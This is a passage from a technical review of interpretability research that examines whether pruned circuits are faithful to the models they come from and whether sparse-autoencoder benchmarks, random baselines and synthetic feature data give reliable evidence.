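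The second rule might still be a real but minor part of the model, which would fit its lower accuracy on same-gender sentences. Even then, a circuit with only that rule would describe the wrong part of the model. Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would expose the error here, but only because Drori knew which alternative rule to look for.

### How normalisation helps small circuits

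A transformer's final normalisation layer rescales the activation to a standard size before the model predicts the next word. Pruning shrinks the activation, so the layer amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total signal of 10, and the rest of the activation has a length of 20 at right angles to that direction. The table shows the signal divided by the length of the whole activation. For the mean ablation row, suppose also that the averages of the removed nodes have a length of 15 and favour neither answer.

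| Nodes kept | Signal | Everything else | Signal after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 3, others set to zero | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 3, others set to their averages | 0.6 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 3, others set to zero, original scale kept | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

With zero ablation, three nodes give a stronger signal than all 50 do in the full model. When Drori made the pruned model use the full model's scale, the circuits needed to reach the same error were much larger. Attribution graphs avoid this particular problem because they freeze normalisation.

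Keeping the original scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. Circuits found this way did better on same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the worse result in the smaller model.

The table also suggests why Drori usually got much smaller circuits with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Mean ablation keeps the activation close to its normal size, which leaves less room for amplification. Drori chose zero ablation early on because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it would have given a pronoun circuit of about 100 nodes. A reader working on a related method reported smaller circuits with mean ablation, so the effect depends on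 the model or the method.

Mean ablation leaves at least one source of amplification. After pruning, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, which can strengthen a weak signal. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

No replacement value for a removed component is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect a component's normal value to be zero. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds circuits by replacing the removed connections with their values on a contrasting prompt. When tested with mean ablation instead, two of its circuits for a documentation task scored 0.00, while one in another model scored 0.92. A circuit's score can therefore depend heavily on the replacement values used to find it.

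### Whether the circuit contains the most important nodes

For a more direct test, Drori ablated each node in the full model by itself, ranked the nodes by how much the task error rose, and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined did poorly.

Drori doubts that this is conclusive. Many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text and had no obvious meaning, and they may only keep the activations in their normal range, as a constant would. An ablation ranking can put such units first, as it did with the partly cancelling SAE latents. But the same kind of node also ranked near the top under mean ablation, which would leave a true constant unchanged. The nodes must therefore vary with the input in a way that affects the task, even if nobody can yet describe how.

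The result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that removing the circuit damages the model. Their check shows that the model depends on nodes inside the circuit, but it can't show that the nodes outside are unimportant.

### Random and adversarial ablation

The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once, which can miss important nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 1 point, and two nodes outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the preference at 1, so the circuit passes. Removing only the first lowers the preference to −2, so the model gives the wrong answer.

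A stricter test therefore removes different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If each node has a 50% chance of being removed, a random subset exposes this pair a quarter of the time. An adversarial test instead uses gradients to search for the subset whose removal does the most damage.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. Their units are simple pieces of the weight matrices, and these pieces add up to the original weights. For the prompt "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team used three kinds of pruning to look for the pieces responsible for this prediction.

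| Ablations used in pruning | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Probability under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All others removed together | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are enough to produce "her", and they correspond almost exactly to the pieces with the strongest attributions on the two main pathways of the larger circuit. One pathway carries the fact that a princess is female, and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. The short list therefore includes some important pieces but omits others that the full model uses, including some that suppress other answers. Its higher probability for "her" than the full model's also suggests that it is not faithful, because a faithful circuit should reproduce the model's uncertainty too.

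On a second prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second attention layer's output pieces from the full model, and its probability of a closing angle bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the circuit lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, but left it near 1 when everything outside the circuit was absent. Only the adversarial test correctly showed that the layer mattered.

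It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. With enough freedom, it can break even a faithful circuit by combining small random effects from many unused parts. Using the same set of ablations for a whole batch of texts limits this. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing against the ablations that people would realistically perform. The figure of 150 pieces depends on the test and would probably be higher with a stronger adversary.

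### Whether sparse weights still help

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse weights. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the comparison between sparse and dense models with a more faithful pruning method. The ratio of 16 could shrink if the old method favored sparse models, or stay about the same if it made all circuits too small by a similar factor.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) made several such changes in a study of image classifiers. The masks had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and Zhang limited normalisation so that it could not amplify small circuits. Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them to agree equally well with their models. On average, the circuits then contained 15.0% of the nodes in a dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% of the nodes in models with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. Without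 the limit on normalisation, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than those of the sparsest models, which could make the sparse circuits look smaller.

This does not refute the result for language models, because Zhang removed weights after ordinary training, while Gao and colleagues trained the model with few weights. Zhang suggests that only training with few weights puts pressure on a model to organise its computation differently.

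The same study gives some evidence that learned masks can find the right nodes. After removing 70% of a dense model's weights without further training, Zhang restored the removed weights that connected nodes in one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' predicted log-probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. However, these circuits have about 11,000 nodes each, far more than Drori's.

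Other recent work tries to keep the benefits of sparse weights without a separate mask for each task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a much larger share of individual non-zero weights can be explained in sparse models than in dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of an existing dense model as products of sparse matrices, which avoids having to train a sparse model. According to Zhang, this also gives smaller circuits at the same level of agreement with the model.

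## Random baselines and synthetic benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Drori's pruning method found an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task, so finding a circuit was weak evidence about the language model. SAE scores need the same kind of control, because a high score for reconstruction or interpretability is evidence of learning only if an SAE that had learned less would have scored lower.

### Randomisation checks

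A randomisation check replaces values normally set by training with random ones and recomputes the score. If the score falls sharply, it depended on the trained values. If it hardly changes, it isn't evidence that anything was learned in those values, though they may still reflect a great deal of learning that the score doesn't measure.

An experimenter can randomise the language model or the SAE. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the SAEs still produced apparent features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomises the SAE instead. It compares ordinary SAEs on the usual tests with SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values during training.

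### Recovering 3,200 known features

The first experiment used artificial data with known features, which were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if the closest latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200), while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features were present on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

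The figure of 7% to 9% is less bad than it sounds, because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences at these frequencies, so an SAE that learned only those could reconstruct much of the data. This explanation doesn't apply to the result with equal frequencies. In that case, an SAE can apparently approximate most activations fairly well with 20 wrong directions, because it has thousands to choose from in only 100 dimensions.

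Interference also makes these data harder than they look. If every active feature has strength 1, together they add interference of about √(20/100) = 0.45 to the reading along any other direction. An active feature reads about 1, but so many features are absent that around 40 of them will read higher than that by chance. TopK's near-perfect result shows that an SAE can still learn the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict sparsity limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK had no such advantage on real activations.

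### Frozen parts on real activations

For a language model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines instead:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
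- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the latents' directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. Interpretability is an automated score based on descriptions of latents. Sparse probing here uses one or five latents per concept. RAVEL, the causal editing test, copies latent activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model output Japan as the country of Paris without changing its other answers about Paris.

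In the headline results, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the baselines' probing score comes from the frozen decoder, while their other two scores come from the soft-frozen decoder. The detailed results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 are less even.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
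|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Over three training seeds, several designs and three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of one-latent probing and 20 of 30 of causal editing. The team drew the random directions for the frozen decoder in the table to match the covariance of real activations, which improved its scores. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance fell to 0.43, though one-latent probing fell only to 0.67.

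The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. By that standard, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to useless. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The near-ties in those layers therefore provide very little evidence about what the trained SAEs had learned.

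Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the frozen and soft-frozen decoders come with fully trained encoders. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so the test is sensitive to a random encoder. But it doesn't measure whether a latent's direction is right, and researchers use that direction whenever they steer with the latent or ablate it.

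### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking results, so it matters how much it could learn. Write r for a latent's random starting direction and u for a direction at right angles to it. At a cosine of 0.8, the latent's direction is

0.8r + 0.6u

and training can choose u freely. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, r is almost at right angles to any given feature. The latent can therefore turn u towards the feature and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Among 73,728 completely random directions, the closest would typically reach only about 0.09.

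Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen latent can point exactly at an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a partial match of 0.6. Their results with stricter limits suggest that partial matches matter.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
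|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (completely frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Probing and editing performance falls little between 0.80 and 0.95, as the team emphasises, but going from 0.95 to a completely frozen decoder reduces reconstruction and editing performance far more than going from 0.80 to 0.95 does. Even a small learned part makes a large difference, so the soft-frozen SAE is better described as partly trained than as random. It also resembles an early stage of normal training. One ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training steps, when most directions had barely moved, and 86% at the end.

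The baselines still show that an SAE can score well on these tests with directions far from those it would learn in full training, but this doesn't mean that fully trained SAEs learn nothing more.

### An audit of SAEBench

Most of these tests belong to SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of its measures by repeating each one on the same SAE with five random seeds, tracking the scores of SAEs during training, and comparing some of the measures with the ground truth on synthetic data.

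Besides probing, interpretability and RAVEL, the audit covers two measures based on ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents for one profession and measures whether the classifier for that profession loses more accuracy than the classifiers for others. Both measures depend on how many top-ranked latents the tester ablates.

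Let s be the standard deviation of a score across seeds, estimated from five runs. If two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Measure | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true recovery | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
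| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | – | improves |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 | improves |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | – | improves |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | – | improves |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | declines in 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | declines |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | improves |
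| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | declines |

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. At the usual setting of ten latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and true recovery ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP at ten latents had no correlation with true recovery, and the smallest reliable difference between TPP scores was larger than the score itself.

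The most reliable measure was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The check on synthetic data tested probing in general, so it supports sae-probes only indirectly. Probing scores also reached a ceiling in that check. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE recognised single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

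All the measures had trouble detecting small differences, which are what researchers usually want to detect. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the four versions that could be distinguished from chance. Four of those scores measure reconstruction, and the other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several other scores, a different version ranked first with each seed. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but 0.08 for the similar ones.

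This noise also affects the comparison with frozen baselines. The reported gap in probing, 0.72 against 0.69, is smaller than the smallest reliable difference for that test. The threshold doesn't apply exactly, because Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three trained SAEs, but a real advantage of that size would be hard to detect with a test this noisy.

The audit also includes a randomisation check, in which Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. The score on sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and interpretability at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Even the best measure therefore does not change when the decoder is completely scrambled. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so results up to about that level are not evidence of learning. It scored only 0.291 on RAVEL, far below the frozen baselines,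 presumably because none of its parts had been trained to compensate for the random ones.

### How SynthSAEBench builds its data

The artificial data in the audit come from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. Earlier toy models often had fewer than ten features. This benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and generates each activation in four steps:

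1. Draw which features are present, with some correlation between them. Common features are far more frequent than rare ones.
2. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A specific feature can be present only with its more general parent, and at most one child of the same parent can be present.
3. Give each present feature a strength. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Add up the features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, and a constant vector.

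The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit whatever part of the activation remains, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error.

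Each latent can also serve as a detector for its closest feature. The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary classifiers trained on labels. The classifiers' higher score shows that the information needed for better detection was available. Interference is also much weaker than in the data with 3,200 features. By the same calculation, it is roughly √(34/768) = 0.21, so an absent feature would almost never produce as high a reading as a present one.

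### How far the assumptions decide the result

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, the case SAEs were designed for, so an SAE design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. This conclusion holds only if the artificial data are easier in every respect. They may not be, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap. Real features may also have helpful structure that random directions lack.

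The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in real models, including Matryoshka SAEs' good probing and poor reconstruction. This is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since its designers included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that both cause problems for SAEs.

Matryoshka generally still led on recovery when the team varied the data's correlations, frequencies and hierarchy depth. But when feature strengths varied more, the standard L1 design matched the true directions most closely. The best design therefore depends on how much feature strengths vary in language models, which nobody has measured.

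The results also depend on how people train the SAEs, so a ranking of designs from one training setup may not hold in another. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between each feature and its closest latent at an L0 of 20, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. The two teams used slightly different measures of recovery, and only Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also added a loss term to keep Matryoshka latents from becoming permanently inactive at low L0, which might partly explain the reversal.

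### Interpretability and steering

Researchers often use SAEBench's interpretability score as a stand-in for usefulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested that assumption on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six values of L0. They measured usefulness by steering. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

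Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with an L0 of about 50, and was not clearly different from zero with an L0 of 160 or more.

Most latents steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words rose or fell, and selected the latents with large changes. Using only these latents raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B. They tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates these gains somewhat.

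After this selection of effective latents, the rank correlation between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain in steering score was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Interpretability could still correlate positively with the final steering score, so this result does not show that interpretability stops mattering once effective latents are chosen. For example, suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, even though it gains only 100% and the other gains 200%.

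Both results also concern averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the latents with clear descriptions within one SAE are the ones that steer well. The best-supported conclusion is that an interpretability score only weakly predicts steering performance, and that measuring a latent's effect on the output is a much better way to choose latents for steering.

### Recovered latents that are never active

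Artificial data let researchers check whether a latent that matches a true feature also responds to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* did this with a small network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. It counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between the feature and a latent's direction was at least 0.9. A good TopK SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. A poor SAE recovered 18, and three of those had the same problem. Ablating these latents had no effect on the features they matched.

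The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 closest latents never responded to their features. Most of the matches in that run were below the 0.9 threshold, so few of the 17 would have counted as recovered.

The failures in the good SAE occur because the network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation can't be negative, so it responds to only one feature of the pair. The recovery test ignores signs, so it counts both features as recovered. These false matches had cosine similarities above 0.999.

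These latents still have some causal effect. Subtracting the latent's direction raised the feature it had failed to activate on, and in one case that feature changed 310 times as much as the others did on average. Such a latent would be useless for monitoring the feature but good for steering it. The audit also tried 83 concepts in GPT-2 with a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active on the test sentences for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

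SynthSAEBench also ignores signs when measuring direction, but nearly opposite features should be rare among random directions in 768 dimensions. The benchmark's F1 score would also reveal the problem, because it compares when latents are active with when features are active.

### Practice in late 2026

Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score for a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines on the same data and comparing the SAE with them separately on each measure. The two proposals complement each other. Only reconstruction and RAVEL would detect a scrambled decoder, and the baselines show how much of a score an SAE can reach without full training.

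Good results on all of these measures would still leave gaps. A wrong dictionary can score better on reconstruction than the true one, and none of the measures tests whether a latent would reappear in another training run. The scores also describe an SAE as a whole, and usually come from random latents or from latents chosen for a benchmark concept. Someone who reads the ten top-ranked latents for a particular behaviour needs to test those ten, by checking when they are active and how changing them affects the output.

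Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority in 2025, after SAEs did worse than simpler methods on a safety-related probing task. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*.
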